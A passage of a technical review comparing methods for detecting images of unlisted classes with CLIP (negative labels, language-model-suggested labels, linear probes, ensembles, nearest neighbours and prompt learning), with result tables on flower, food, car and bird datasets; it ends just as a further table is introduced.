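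More flower figures come from research on prompt learning, which uses labelled photographs to adjust the class prompts. Researchers call the classes with training photographs "base" and the others "new", so detecting images of new classes is a held-out-class test. In *DeCoOp*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) split each of 11 datasets into equal halves of base and new classes, and scored images by the highest probability of any base class. They report AUROC for trained methods, and also for ordinary CLIP ViT-B/16 and their prompt ensemble, neither of which needs training. The ensemble combines several classifiers built from different prompts.

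| Dataset | CLIP, one prompt | CLIP, prompt ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 92.66% | 92.21% |
| Food-101 | 89.88% | 90.26% |
| Stanford Cars | 86.24% | 87.46% |
| Oxford Flowers | 84.92% | 87.78% |

Detection works better on flowers here than in Meyer's thesis, as expected from a model with smaller patches. Flowers also gain the most from the ensemble, almost 3 points, perhaps because a single prompt represents an ambiguous or rare flower name less reliably than a popular dish.

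However, the clear lead that flowers had over cars in Meyer's thesis disappears. With one prompt, flowers score slightly below cars, and with the ensemble the two are almost level. The single-prompt figure for cars is also 17.5 points higher than Cao and colleagues' MCM result with the same size of encoder. The way the classes were split may explain this gap. Zhou and colleagues say the halves are equal but don't say they were chosen at random. Car labels begin with the manufacturer, so cutting an alphabetical list in the middle would put nearly all of a manufacturer's cars in the same half. An unlisted Volvo would then have no listed Volvo to match. The same cut would do little to keep similar dishes in the same half, and Zhou and colleagues' figure for dishes is close to Cao and colleagues'.

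Another possible explanation is that the detector had the names of the new classes. Zhou and colleagues assume that these names are available during testing, and their formula for class probabilities includes both base and new classes. But if the zero-shot results used the new names, Food-101 should have scored well above 89.88%, since oracle labels raised its score to 97.79% in Cao and colleagues' test. The 89.88% looks more like a result from the base names alone. Because of this uncertainty, the 84.92% for flowers is not directly comparable with MCM's results on Cao and colleagues' datasets.

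DeCoOp, Zhou and colleagues' method, reached 95.75% on flowers and 97.59% on dishes. It trains on 16 labelled photographs per base class, treating some of the base classes as new during training, and it can also use the names of the real new classes. Its improvement over ordinary CLIP therefore doesn't show how much the photographs or the names would contribute alone.

These three comparisons include no oracle-label result for flowers, but Zhou and colleagues' classification results give a rough idea of what CLIP could achieve with the missing names. When CLIP had to choose only among the classes in the correct half of Oxford Flowers, its accuracy was 72.74%, the harmonic mean of the accuracies for the two halves. When it chose among all 102 names, its accuracy was 67.28%. So for roughly 5% of the photographs, CLIP chose a name from the wrong half when it would otherwise have chosen the correct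 one. The other misnamed photographs may also have been given a name from the wrong half, so the total share given such a name is between about 5% and 33%.

For Food-101, the same calculation gives a range of about 5% to 15%. Once CLIP has all the names, flowers could be almost as easy as dishes if most of its mistakes stay within the same half, or considerably harder if it often confuses listed flowers with unlisted ones, such as geraniums with pelargoniums. A random split into two halves of 51 has a 50.5% chance of separating any such pair, so the result for flowers will depend partly on which pairs are separated.

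## Adding names for classes that might appear

Giving the detector the true names of the unlisted dishes cuts the number it wrongly accepts by about three quarters. A deployed system doesn't have those names, so several methods guess them or find a substitute.

A guessed name becomes a negative label. The detector writes a prompt for it, such as "a photo of a tree mallow", and adds its similarity to the softmax. With $n_i$ for the similarity to negative label $i$ and $L$ negative labels in all, the MCM score becomes

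$$S = \max_{k \le K} \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\tau) + \sum_{i=1}^{L}\exp(n_i/\tau)}$$

The probabilities of the known classes and the negative labels now add up to one, so a negative label that matches the image well lowers the probabilities of the known classes, and the score falls.

The probability a negative label takes from the known names depends on the temperature. At temperature 0.01, a negative label whose similarity to the image is 0.01 higher than the best known name's gets 2.7 times that name's probability. At temperature 1, it gets only 1% more, and negative labels affect the score almost entirely by changing the mean similarity that MCM subtracts. Suppose the flower identifier has 51 known names and 500 negative labels, and that the negative label "tree mallow" fits a photograph 0.04 better than the average name. Including it raises the mean by about 0.00007,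 so a single correct guess makes almost no difference at temperature 1 unless the score gives it extra weight.

### Labels from the photograph

In *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe ZOC, the method Meyer compared with MCM on held-out flowers. ZOC takes its labels from the image itself, using a text decoder trained on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. For each new image, it keeps the 35 most likely words at each position in the caption and uses them all as negative labels. The total probability of these labels is the image's score for being unknown.

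ZOC can detect an unknown class even if its decoder doesn't produce the name of that class. In one example, the known classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog, and the photograph shows a boat. The decoder doesn't produce "boat", but its other words match the picture better than the six known names do. On CIFAR-100, with 20 everyday categories known and 80 unknown, ZOC had an average AUROC of 82.1%, compared with 78.1% for CLIP's largest softmax probability.

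Fine-grained classes are harder because MS-COCO captions rarely use specific names. Esmaeilpour and colleagues show an espresso photograph for which the decoder generates "coffee". Espresso is a known class, but "coffee" fits the picture so well that ZOC gives the picture a high score for being unknown. A flower identifier would have the same problem if the decoder generated "flower" for a listed mallow. The word also fits an unlisted tree mallow, so it would raise the unknown score for both flowers without helping to tell them apart.

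### Trained "no" prompts

*CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids guessing names. CLIPN gives every known class a second prompt with the opposite meaning, such as "a photo without a mallow". Ordinary CLIP handles such prompts badly. When Wang and colleagues compared dog photographs with prompts saying that a dog or a cat was present or absent, the similarities for all four kinds of prompt overlapped.

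They therefore trained a second text encoder for the "no" prompts on about three million captioned images, starting from a copy of CLIP's text encoder and leaving the image encoder unchanged. They trained the new encoder to match each image with the "no" versions of other images' captions, but not with the "no" version of its own. The training also pushes the vector of each "no" caption away from that of the ordinary caption.

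For each known class $k$, CLIPN compares the image's similarity to the ordinary prompt, $s_k$, with its similarity to the "no" prompt, $s_k^{\text{no}}$:

$$p_k^{\text{no}} = \frac{\exp(s_k^{\text{no}}/\tau)}{\exp(s_k/\tau) + \exp(s_k^{\text{no}}/\tau)}$$

The more accurate of its two scoring rules then combines this with the ordinary class probabilities $p_k$:

$$S_{\text{CLIPN}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,(1 - p_k^{\text{no}})$$

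A photograph that could be either a mallow or a pink primrose, both listed classes, can still score high if neither class's "no" prompt fits it. MCM would give it a lower score because no single name matches much better than the others.

CLIPN may not learn much about similar species from its training. The "other images" in a training batch are chosen at random, so most of their captions differ from the photograph in obvious ways. CLIPN learns to reject the label "mallow" for a photo of a car, but it seldom has to do so for a photo of a tree mallow.

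CLIPN still had the highest AUROC on held-out birds and cars in Cao and colleagues' comparison. Part of that lead may come from the underlying model, since Wang and colleagues built CLIPN on an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, whereas Cao and colleagues used OpenAI's CLIP for their own method. If they tested CLIPN in its published form, it would have benefited from OpenCLIP's ability to match car names to images.

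### Words from a dictionary

NegLabel chooses as labels the words in a large vocabulary that are farthest from the known classes. For each candidate word, it computes the similarity between the word's text vector and that of each known class, then uses a value near the highest of these similarities as the word's closeness to the known classes. *CLIPScope* (Fu, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes this procedure and uses a variant of it with the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database of English.

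The program judges how close a word is to the known classes by the similarity score that about 5% of those classes exceed. If it used the highest score, one odd class name could exclude a useful word. With 51 flowers, the score it uses belongs to around the third or fourth most similar name. A word could therefore be almost a synonym for one flower name and still count as distant, if that name is as unusual as "bird of paradise".

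In its basic form, the NegLabel score is the share of the probability that all the known names receive together:

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(s_k/\tau) + \sum_{i=1}^{L}\exp(n_i/\tau)}$$

The temperature is 0.01. NegLabel also divides the negative labels into groups and combines the groups' results. Without the groups, the formula has the same form as ZOC's score with the direction reversed. Because it adds up the terms for all the known names, a photograph's score doesn't drop when it matches two listed flowers equally well.

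If $A$ is the sum over the known names and $B$ the sum over the negative labels, the score is $A/(A+B)$, which ranks images in exactly the same order as

$$\log A - \log B$$

Up to the constant factor $\tau$, this is the energy score for the known names minus the same score for the negative labels. If the negative labels are unrelated to flowers, the second term can correct for images that match all kinds of text well, but it does not directly compare one flower with another.

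Distant words work well against unrelated images. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, with ImageNet-1K as the known set, NegLabel accepted 1.91% of the iNaturalist plants as known, compared with 32.20% for MCM. Its FPR95 averaged 25.4% over the four usual sets of unrelated images, compared with 43.9% for MCM.

CLIPScope takes words from both ends of the ranking, the 5,000 farthest and the 5,000 nearest. Fu and colleagues argue that distant words don't cover the unknown images that are hardest to detect, those close to the known classes. With ImageNet-1K as the known set, CLIPScope accepted 12.95% of the iNaturalist plants when it used only the farthest words, 1.01% when it used only the nearest, and 1.29% when it used both. On Places and Textures, however, it did slightly better with only the farthest words than with only the nearest. Fu and colleagues did not test CLIPScope on a split of similar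 classes.

Most of CLIPScope's improvement over NegLabel comes from a different change, which divides an image's score by its best-matching class's share of all best matches so far. The reasoning is that known classes matched to many images are probably also matched to many images from unknown classes. This adjustment lowered CLIPScope's average FPR95 from 35.4%, which was worse than NegLabel's, to 20.9%.

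The adjustment could work poorly in a flower identifier. Every class in the ImageNet test has the same number of known images, so a class that is assigned unusually many images has probably attracted unknown ones. But people using a flower app photograph roses far more often than great masterworts, so the detector would lower the scores of genuine roses. A run of unlisted tree mallows would also lower the scores of genuine mallows that came later.

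### Why close labels also reject known flowers

To detect an unlisted flower, the detector needs a label that describes it better than any known name does. Such a label usually has to be close to a known class, so it can also match photographs of that class.

For example, suppose that the Oxford Flowers class "mallow" is known and "tree mallow" is unknown. Along with "tree mallow", a dictionary or language model could supply "Malva", the Latin genus name and nearly a synonym of "mallow", or "musk mallow", a particular kind of mallow. The table uses invented similarities for a photograph of a musk mallow, which belongs to the known class, and a photograph of a tree mallow, which does not. Each photograph has a similarity of 0.31 with "mallow", 0.32 with its own more specific name and 0.30 with the other's. The scores follow NegLabel's formula without groups and ignore the other 50 known names.

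| Negative labels | Musk mallow (known) | Tree mallow (unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 unrelated words, each with a similarity of 0.12 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| The same, plus "tree mallow" | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus "musk mallow" | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| The same, plus both | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The 10,000 unrelated words take less than 0.01% of the probability from either flower. Adding "tree mallow" alone ranks the photographs correctly, while adding "musk mallow" alone reverses them. With both labels, the scores are low but tied, so the detector can't tell the photographs apart even though the right name is included.

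Steak presents the same problem in Food-101. In Cao and colleagues' example split, steak is a known class and filet mignon is an unknown one. The detector needs "filet mignon" as a negative label, but filet mignon is a steak, and some photographs in the steak class may well show that cut. Adding "ribeye" and "sirloin" would take even more probability from the steak class, although neither is one of the unknown classes.

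*NegRefine* tries to prevent such false rejections by having a language model remove subcategories of the known classes, as well as proper nouns, from the list. For mallow, this could usefully remove "musk mallow". But the model might also remove "tree mallow", since a tree mallow can reasonably be considered a kind of mallow. Removing "filet mignon" as a kind of steak would be even more reasonable. The filter relies on the ordinary meaning of the words, while a held-out-class test follows the dataset's labels, in which steak and filet mignon are separate classes. For a car classifier, removing proper nouns could also delete the names of nearly all the unlisted car models.

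Removing labels by similarity has the same weakness. When Cao and colleagues used 20 everyday categories as the known set, too many known images matched the suggested names, so they dropped any suggestion whose text vector had a cosine similarity above 0.85 with a known class. If "tree mallow" and "mallow" exceed that threshold, the rule would remove "tree mallow", the most useful label for that flower.

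An experiment by Cao and colleagues shows that false rejections are common with dishes. They tested a strict rule that gives an image the lowest possible score whenever a guessed name matches it better than every known name. On the held-out dishes, FPR95 rose to 100%. This can happen only if at least 5% of the photographs of known dishes matched a guessed name best and so received the lowest score. Because the threshold must accept 95% of the photographs of known dishes, it then drops to the lowest score and accepts every image.

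Fu and colleagues tested overlapping labels by adding all 1,000 known class names to CLIPScope's negative labels. The results hardly changed, and they concluded that the method is robust to overlap. But the test is too lenient for the part of the score that uses negative labels, because adding every known name changes $A/(A+B)$ to $A/(2A+B)$, which lowers all the values but leaves their order the same. A list with synonyms for mallow and steak but none for sunflower or edamame is harmful because it lowers the scores of some known classes more than others.

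### Asking a language model for labels

Cao and colleagues developed EOE, which prompts a language model with the known class names to generate names of other things. They wrote a separate prompt for each type of novelty.

| Prompt | What it asks for | Example of known classes | Suggested labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Things that look like the broad categories of the known classes but are unrelated to them | All the Food-101 dishes | Orchid, watermelon, sunflower, neon graffiti |
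| Near | For each known class, things that look similar but belong to a different category | Horse | Zebra, giraffe, deer |
| Fine-grained | Other members of the same category that are missing from the list | 50 Food-101 dishes | Lychee, chicken tacos, durian, affogato, pizza |

The model doesn't follow the instructions exactly. Watermelon is hardly unrelated to food, and a zebra is closely related to a horse.

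Only the fine-grained prompt is a direct request for sibling classes. Given "mallow", the near prompt is meant to produce names of things that look like a mallow but aren't flowers, perhaps a pink paper parasol. Those names might help detect photographs of parasols, but not of tree mallows. The user must therefore know which kind of unknown image to expect before choosing a prompt. A public flower app will receive photographs of cars, ferns and unlisted flowers, so no single prompt covers them all. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that EOE assumes this knowledge but consider it a minor limitation.

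EOE removes suggestions that are identical to a known name, but this leaves synonyms and subtypes on the list. It then scores the image at temperature 1:

$$S_{\text{EOE}} = \frac{\max_{k} \exp(s_k) - \beta\,\max_{i} \exp(n_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{L}\exp(n_i)}$$

The constant $\beta$ is a penalty weight, normally 0.25. It gives the best-matching negative label much more influence than it would have as one of hundreds of terms in the denominator. Cao and colleagues added the penalty because the denominator alone changed the scores too little.

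As $\beta$ rises, the score depends less on the mean and more on the difference between the best known name and the best negative label. At $\beta = 1$ the mean cancels almost completely, leaving $\max_k s_k - \max_i n_i$. Results on held-out dishes are consistent with this approximation. EOE with $\beta = 1$ had an AUROC of 87.92%, and this difference alone had 87.89%.

### EOE's results on held-out classes

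Cao and colleagues tested EOE on the same held-out dishes, pets, cars and birds as the simpler scores, but not on flowers. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model from 2023, to generate 500 labels for each dataset, and averaged the results over three sets of generated labels. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95.

| Method | Food-101 | Oxford-IIIT Pets | Stanford Cars | CUB-200-2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
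| MCM | 91.75% / 43.38% | 84.88% / 63.92% | 68.71% / 83.99% | 67.51% / 83.58% |
| MaxLogit | 90.79% / 41.73% | 88.49% / 65.66% | 74.80% / 72.18% | 73.00% / 76.89% |
| EOE, fine-grained prompt | 91.96% / 37.95% | 90.33% / 52.55% | 71.60% / 76.83% | 73.41% / 74.74% |
| EOE, far prompt | 91.62% / 39.98% | 88.21% / 67.27% | 73.03% / 76.24% | 72.29% / 77.84% |

EOE improves on MCM on all four datasets. AUROC rises by almost 6 points on birds but only 0.21 on dishes, although FPR95 on dishes falls by more than 5 points. The paper reports that EOE reduces FPR95 by an average of 3.59 points compared with MCM, but the average calculated from its results is 8.20. The 3.59 figure is EOE's advantage over MaxLogit.

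MaxLogit is a tougher baseline for EOE because it needs no language model. It does better than EOE on cars and is only 0.41 points behind in AUROC on birds. Averaged over the four datasets, the two methods have nearly the same AUROC, 81.82% for EOE and 81.77% for MaxLogit.

The far prompt produces labels unrelated to birds, yet adding them gives about four-fifths of the improvement over MCM on birds. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on guessing the names of unlisted birds. It probably comes from the change in the mean similarity, which also helped MCM in the tests against unrelated images.

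The results on Pets are the best evidence that guessing sibling names can help. The fine-grained prompt lowers FPR95 to 52.55%, while the far prompt gives 67.27%, which is worse than MCM. Pets has only 19 unknown breeds, so the 500 suggested names probably include most of them.

For food, the guessed names provide only about 3% of the AUROC gain that the true names do, compared with about half for pets, even though a list of 500 foods should also include many of the 51 unlisted dishes. The published example has pizza among its first few suggestions. The wrong guesses are one likely reason for the small gain. All 51 true names describe some of the unknown images, but hundreds of the 500 guesses describe no dish in the test, and images of known dishes can still match them.

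A better language model helps somewhat. Cao and colleagues repeated the dish test with four other models, and all did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixtral-8x7B did best, with an FPR95 of 33.48% and an AUROC of 93.28%, still well short of the 97.79% AUROC with true names.

Changing the request had a smaller effect. On dishes, asking for labels of classes that look similar to the known ones gave an AUROC of 91.96%, asking for dissimilar ones gave 91.67%, and not mentioning appearance gave 90.74%.

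### How many labels, and how much penalty

Cao and colleagues also varied the penalty weight and the number of labels. The table shows the results with 500 labels, again listing AUROC before FPR95.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Food-101 | Oxford-IIIT Pets | Stanford Cars | CUB-200-2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.61% / 41.13% | 87.94% / 59.90% | 69.55% / 80.90% | 71.29% / 79.65% |
| 0.25 | 91.96% / 37.95% | 90.33% / 52.55% | 71.60% / 76.83% | 73.41% / 74.74% |
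| 0.5 | 91.35% / 37.50% | 91.88% / 44.53% | 72.77% / 73.42% | 74.18% / 70.57% |
| 0.75 | 89.92% / 40.60% | 92.48% / 38.03% | 72.77% / 70.12% | 73.27% / 69.35% |
| 1 | 87.92% / 45.39% | 92.05% / 36.57% | 71.33% / 70.10% | 71.12% / 70.14% |

A strong penalty improves detection for pets, lowering FPR95 from 59.90% to 36.57%, but worsens it for dishes, where AUROC falls by almost 4 points and FPR95 rises. The strong penalty relies heavily on the best negative label, which is risky if known dishes often match a guessed name. Cao and colleagues recommend a weight between 0.25 and 0.5. To find the best weight for a new flower list, a developer needs examples of both known and unknown flowers, not just the names.

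More negative labels don't reliably help. With $\beta = 0.25$, AUROC on dishes was 91.83% with 100 labels, 90.13% with 300 and 91.96% with 500. The result with 300 is below that of MCM, which uses no negative labels.

The drop at 300 probably comes from a broad difference between those lists and the others, for example many variations on the same dishes, rather than from a few badly chosen synonyms. AUROC was also low, at 90.03%, when the penalty weight was zero. The labels then affect the score almost only through their mean, which a few names out of 350 can't change much. GPT-3.5 Turbo does repeat itself in long lists. Its suggestions for ImageNet-1K go through the same series of landscapes several times, including "lavender field", "misty woodland scene" and "tropical island getaway", so 300 labels can amount to far fewer different names.

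### Labels that work without naming the right class

Cao and colleagues argue that a negative label can help even if it isn't the unknown image's true name. In their test with everyday categories, photographs of steam locomotives matched the suggested label "submarine" better than any other known or suggested name. When they swapped the known and unknown sets, antelopes matched "giraffe". Although both labels are wrong, they correctly mark the images as unknown.

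This works because the known classes are far apart. None of the ten looks much like a steam locomotive, so even a loose label such as "submarine" can fit better than any of them. But a tree mallow already closely matches the known class "mallow", so adding "hollyhock", another flower in the mallow family, would help only if it fit better. The more the known classes resemble the unknown ones, the closer an incorrect added label must be to the correct one to help.

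### Labels from models that see the image

EOE's language models received only the list of class names. A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, could suggest labels for each photograph, as ZOC's decoder does. Because it is trained on far more than the MS-COCO captions used to train that decoder, it might produce "tree mallow" where ZOC produces "flower". The detector would then need a handful of labels per image instead of 500 for the whole list, so known dishes should have fewer wrong names to match.

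Synonyms could still make a known flower look out-of-distribution. For a known mallow, the model might suggest "musk mallow" or "Malva moschata", and either could match the photograph better than "mallow". The suggested label would be too specific, whereas ZOC's mistake with espresso came from one that was too general. To avoid this, the model would have to check whether its suggestion belongs to one of the known classes, using the same definitions as the list. If it could do that reliably from the photograph, it would have determined whether the flower was listed before CLIP compared any vectors.

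The held-out-class results for ZOC and EOE don't show how well a detector would work with labels suggested by a multimodal model, because ZOC's decoder is much more limited than such a model and EOE's language model receives no images. A useful test would split flowers or dishes into known and unknown classes, use the multimodal model to generate labels for images from both halves, and count how many images of known classes the detector rejects because of those labels.

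## Adding labelled images of the known classes

Negative labels, synonyms and descriptions all depend on CLIP's text encoder. A developer with labelled photographs of the 51 listed flowers can instead give the detector examples of each species. This helps only if CLIP's image vectors contain the details that distinguish the species.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple way to find out what the image vectors contain. It is a linear classifier that learns from CLIP's image vectors while the image encoder stays fixed:

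1. Run each labelled photograph through the image encoder and store its vector $v$ together with its class.
2. For each class $k$, learn a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, so that $w_k \cdot v + b_k$ tends to be highest for the right class.
3. For a new photograph, compute the 51 values, convert them into probabilities with a softmax, and use the largest probability as the score.

Classification from names has almost the same form, with the text vector $t_k$ in place of $w_k$ and no constants. However, $t_k$ is computed from the class name, while $w_k$ is learned from labelled images. If two listed flowers differ mainly in how their petals overlap, which captions rarely mention, the difference between their text vectors will barely reflect the petals, but a probe can learn weights that do.

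Meyer compared the two approaches with the same encoder, ViT-B/32. A probe raised accuracy from 66.3% to 93.9% on Oxford Flowers, from 59.7% to 77.6% on Stanford Cars and from 52.1% to 71.0% on the bird dataset CUB-200-2011. The image vectors therefore contain most of the information needed to tell the flower species apart, but comparing them with the class names does not make use of it. This is less clear for birds, since the probe still misclassifies 29% of them. A probe on a larger CLIP encoder reached 85.1% on birds, so the smaller encoder probably loses some detail.

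High accuracy on listed flowers doesn't guarantee that the probe will reject unlisted ones. Training favours a feature only if it helps separate the listed classes from one another. If leaf shape distinguishes a mallow from an unlisted tree mallow but doesn't help separate any two listed species, training doesn't favour it.

### Held-out textures and satellite images

In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) tested probes on held-out classes from two specialised datasets. They treated 23 of the 47 categories as known in Textures, a collection of surface close-ups, and 19 of the 38 types of land and landmark as known in PatternNet, a set of satellite images.

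The paper compares zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16, a linear probe on the same encoder, and a ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the known classes. The score is the largest softmax probability in each case. The last row shows the paper's proposed method, which averages the three classifiers' probabilities.

| Classifier | Textures: accuracy | Textures: AUROC | Satellite: accuracy | Satellite: AUROC |
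|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 55.76% | 59.63% | 70.12% | 72.50% |
| Linear probe | 83.70% | 80.74% | 99.59% | 96.32% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-18 | 79.46% | 71.53% | 99.78% | 94.91% |
| Average of the three | 84.57% | 77.70% | 99.86% | 94.30% |

Zero-shot CLIP and the probe use the same image encoder, so the difference between their results comes from replacing the class names with labelled images. The probe closes 52% of the gap between zero-shot CLIP's AUROC and a perfect score on textures, and 87% on satellite images. Even the ResNet-18, which was not trained on captions, does much better than zero-shot CLIP.

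The textures remain hard partly because some known and unknown categories are so similar. "Polka-dotted" and "striped" are known, while "dotted" and "lined" are unknown, and people might not agree on which label fits a particular fabric. The results come from only one split of each dataset.

Negative labels made held-out classes harder to detect on these datasets. NegLabel had an AUROC of 55.03% on held-out textures, compared with 61.84% for MCM at temperature 1, and 65.85% on held-out satellite classes, compared with 71.85%. Against unrelated images, the same labels raised the average AUROC from 86.91% to 90.67% for textures and from 86.81% to 98.49% for satellite images. The distant words that NegLabel chooses can also describe a known texture. A photograph of a woven basket may match the name of a household object better than it matches "woven".

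A larger encoder improved results on textures only modestly. With ViT-L/14, MCM reached 65.87% and NegLabel 63.69%, both far below the 80.74% that a probe reached on the smaller ViT-B/16.

None of these images are flowers or dishes, so the size of the gains may not carry over. Textures are also an unusual kind of class, because a piece of cloth can be both woven and striped, whereas a flower belongs to one species. But the probe helped when the names worked badly and the image vectors separated the known classes well, and Meyer's accuracy figures show the same conditions for flowers. With labelled images, accuracy rose by about 28 points on both flowers and textures.

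Meyer's probe on a larger encoder reached 92.4% AUROC on held-out flowers, which fits this explanation. Labelled images probably help less with dishes, because CLIP already matches most of them to the right name. Neither Meyer nor Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a probe on held-out dishes.

### Averaging three classifiers

The method in *COOkeD* combines the three classifiers by averaging the probability that each gives to class $k$:

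$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{3}\left(p_k^{\text{names}} + p_k^{\text{probe}} + p_k^{\text{trained}}\right)$$

The score is then either the largest averaged probability or the entropy, $-\sum_k \bar{p}_k \log \bar{p}_k$, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Entropy worked better for detecting unrelated images, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues use it for most of their results.

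Averaging helps because classifiers that learned in different ways may disagree about an unknown image. In an invented example, the three classifiers give a tree mallow these probabilities:

| Classifier | Mallow | Pink primrose | Petunia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear probe | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Trained classifier | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

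Each classifier is fairly confident, but the largest averaged probability is only 0.37. If all three had chosen "mallow" with the same confidence, it would have been 0.70. Taking each classifier's largest probability before averaging gives 0.70 in both cases, which hides the disagreement. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that this version consistently did worst.

On the held-out textures and satellite images, though, the average scored 3.0 and 2.0 points below the probe alone. All three classifiers have equal weight, so zero-shot CLIP can lower the average when its scores are poor. The average did much better when the three were about equally good. With ImageNet-1K as the known set and NINCO's carefully checked images as unknown, the separate AUROCs were between 75.06% and 77.66%, and the average reached 82.22%.

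Held-out dishes may behave more like the ImageNet case than the texture case, because detection with class names alone already works fairly well on them. For flowers, the probe might work better alone or with a larger weight. To choose that weight, the developer would need to run a trial that treats some of the listed species as unknown.

The average also protects against wrong labels, which matters for Food-101 because its creators did not clean the training images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained on a version of CIFAR-100 with about 40% wrong labels and used images from CIFAR-10, a similar dataset, as the unknowns. The trained classifier's AUROC fell from 83.16% to 71.56%, and the probe's from 79.90% to 74.55%. Zero-shot CLIP stayed at 73.99% because it uses no labels. The average of the three fell from 84.32% to 78.00%, still the highest of the four scores. Food-101 probably has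 far fewer wrong labels, so the effect there should be smaller.

### Comparing photographs with photographs

A detector can also use labelled photographs without training a classifier. A nearest-neighbour detector stores the vectors of all the known photographs, computes the new image's similarity to each, and sorts them. With $u_{(m)}$ for the $m$-th most similar stored vector, the score is

$$S_{\text{kNN}} = \cos(v, u_{(m)})$$

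Setting $m$ above one prevents a single odd or mislabelled photograph from determining the result. This score requires only that the stored photographs show known classes, so it doesn't need their labels.

An unlisted flower may look very much like the stored images of known species. The image vectors reflect background, lighting and camera angle as well as the flower, and plain similarity gives these as much weight as the petals. A stored photo of a mallow in a garden could therefore be closer to a photo of an unlisted tree mallow in a similar garden than to a photo of another mallow in a vase. A probe trained on the labelled images can learn to ignore features that vary within a species.

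This is consistent with results that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took from the OpenOOD leaderboard, a public comparison of detectors. The results are for ordinary trained classifiers, so the neighbours come from those classifiers' image vectors, not CLIP's. Each cell gives AUROC.

| Known classes | Related unknowns: largest probability | Related unknowns: nearest neighbours | Unrelated unknowns: largest probability | Unrelated unknowns: nearest neighbours |
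|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 80.18% | 77.76% | 82.40% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 83.34% | 81.57% | 90.13% | 93.16% |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02% | 71.10% | 85.23% | 90.18% |

Nearest neighbours do better on unrelated images in all three cases, and no better or worse on related ones.

Meyer combined stored photographs with class names through TIP-Adapter, an existing method for improving CLIP's classification with a few labelled images. It stores up to 16 image vectors per class. If $z_k$ is the output for class $k$ based on its name and $u_i$ are the stored vectors, the adapter computes

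$$\ell_k = z_k + \alpha \sum_{i \in \text{class } k} \exp\left(-\beta\,(1 - \cos(v, u_i))\right)$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how much the photographs count, and $\beta$ controls how quickly their influence declines as similarity falls. If $\beta$ is 5, a stored photograph with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.61 to the sum, and one with a similarity of 0.7 adds 0.22. The detector then applies MCM to the new values.

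Meyer tested this adapter on the same kind of held-out-class splits as MCM, again averaging over ten random splits:

| Dataset | Accuracy, names only | Accuracy, with adapter | AUROC, MCM | AUROC, MCM with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Flowers | 66.3% | 86.6% | 77.3% | 85.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 59.7% | 68.5% | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| CUB-200-2011 | 52.1% | 61.8% | 63.9% | 66.5% |

Adding sixteen labelled images per class closed more than a third of MCM's shortfall on flowers, but less than a tenth on cars and birds. Classification accuracy also rose by far the most on flowers. Meyer concludes that the adapter improves detection when it greatly improves classification. The table supports this, but the relation is loose, since accuracy rose slightly more on birds than on cars while AUROC rose slightly less.

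The adapter can also be combined with ZOC, which generates words for each image. On flowers, adding the adapter raised ZOC's AUROC from 81.6% to 89.1%, so the photographs and the generated words provide partly different information. But on birds, it lowered ZOC's AUROC from 72.4% to 71.9%.

A second version of the adapter further trains the stored vectors on the same photographs. On flowers, it raised accuracy by more than 9 points over using names alone, to 75.6%, but raised AUROC by only 0.2 points, to 77.5%. The version without training did better on both measures, so Meyer's training settings may not have suited this dataset. Still, classifying the listed flowers more accurately can leave detection of the unlisted ones almost unchanged.

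With few images, a probe may do worse than the adapter because it has to learn each class from scratch. Meyer varied the number of images per class from 2 to 64 on four datasets of everyday objects and traffic signs. The probe did worse than MCM at every sample size, and no better than chance at the smallest. This result may not apply to flowers, which the trial did not include. Some Oxford Flowers classes have only 40 images, including those for testing, yet the probe in the main experiment detected held-out flowers well.

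### Learning the words of the prompt

Prompt learning uses the labelled photographs to improve the text side of CLIP. CoOp, the basic method, replaces "a photo of a" with a few vectors that need not correspond to any real words, and keeps the class name. Training has four steps:

1. Put the learnable vectors in front of each class name and run the result through the text encoder.
2. Compare each training photograph with all the resulting text vectors and compute the class probabilities with a softmax.
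3. Compute the loss, $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is the photograph's correct class.
4. Adjust the learnable vectors to lower the loss, leaving both encoders and the class names unchanged.

The detector then scores new images with MCM or another rule, using the learned prompts instead of the written ones. If four vectors of 512 numbers each replace the four words, training adjusts only 2,048 numbers, compared with more than 26,000 for a probe for 51 flowers. Having fewer numbers to adjust makes CoOp less likely to memorise the training photographs. However, all the classes share the same vectors, so CoOp cannot correct one poor name, such as "thorn apple", independently of the others.

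The loss falls whenever a training photograph gets a higher probability for its own class, and the training set has no photographs for which the model should have low confidence in every class. The learned prompts could therefore become overconfident about unlisted flowers. For example, if training makes the "mallow" prompt match pink, five-petalled flowers more closely, it will also match unlisted tree mallows more closely.

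Results from the held-out-class test by Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happens. The table gives AUROC. CoCoOp is a version of CoOp that adjusts the prompt to each image.

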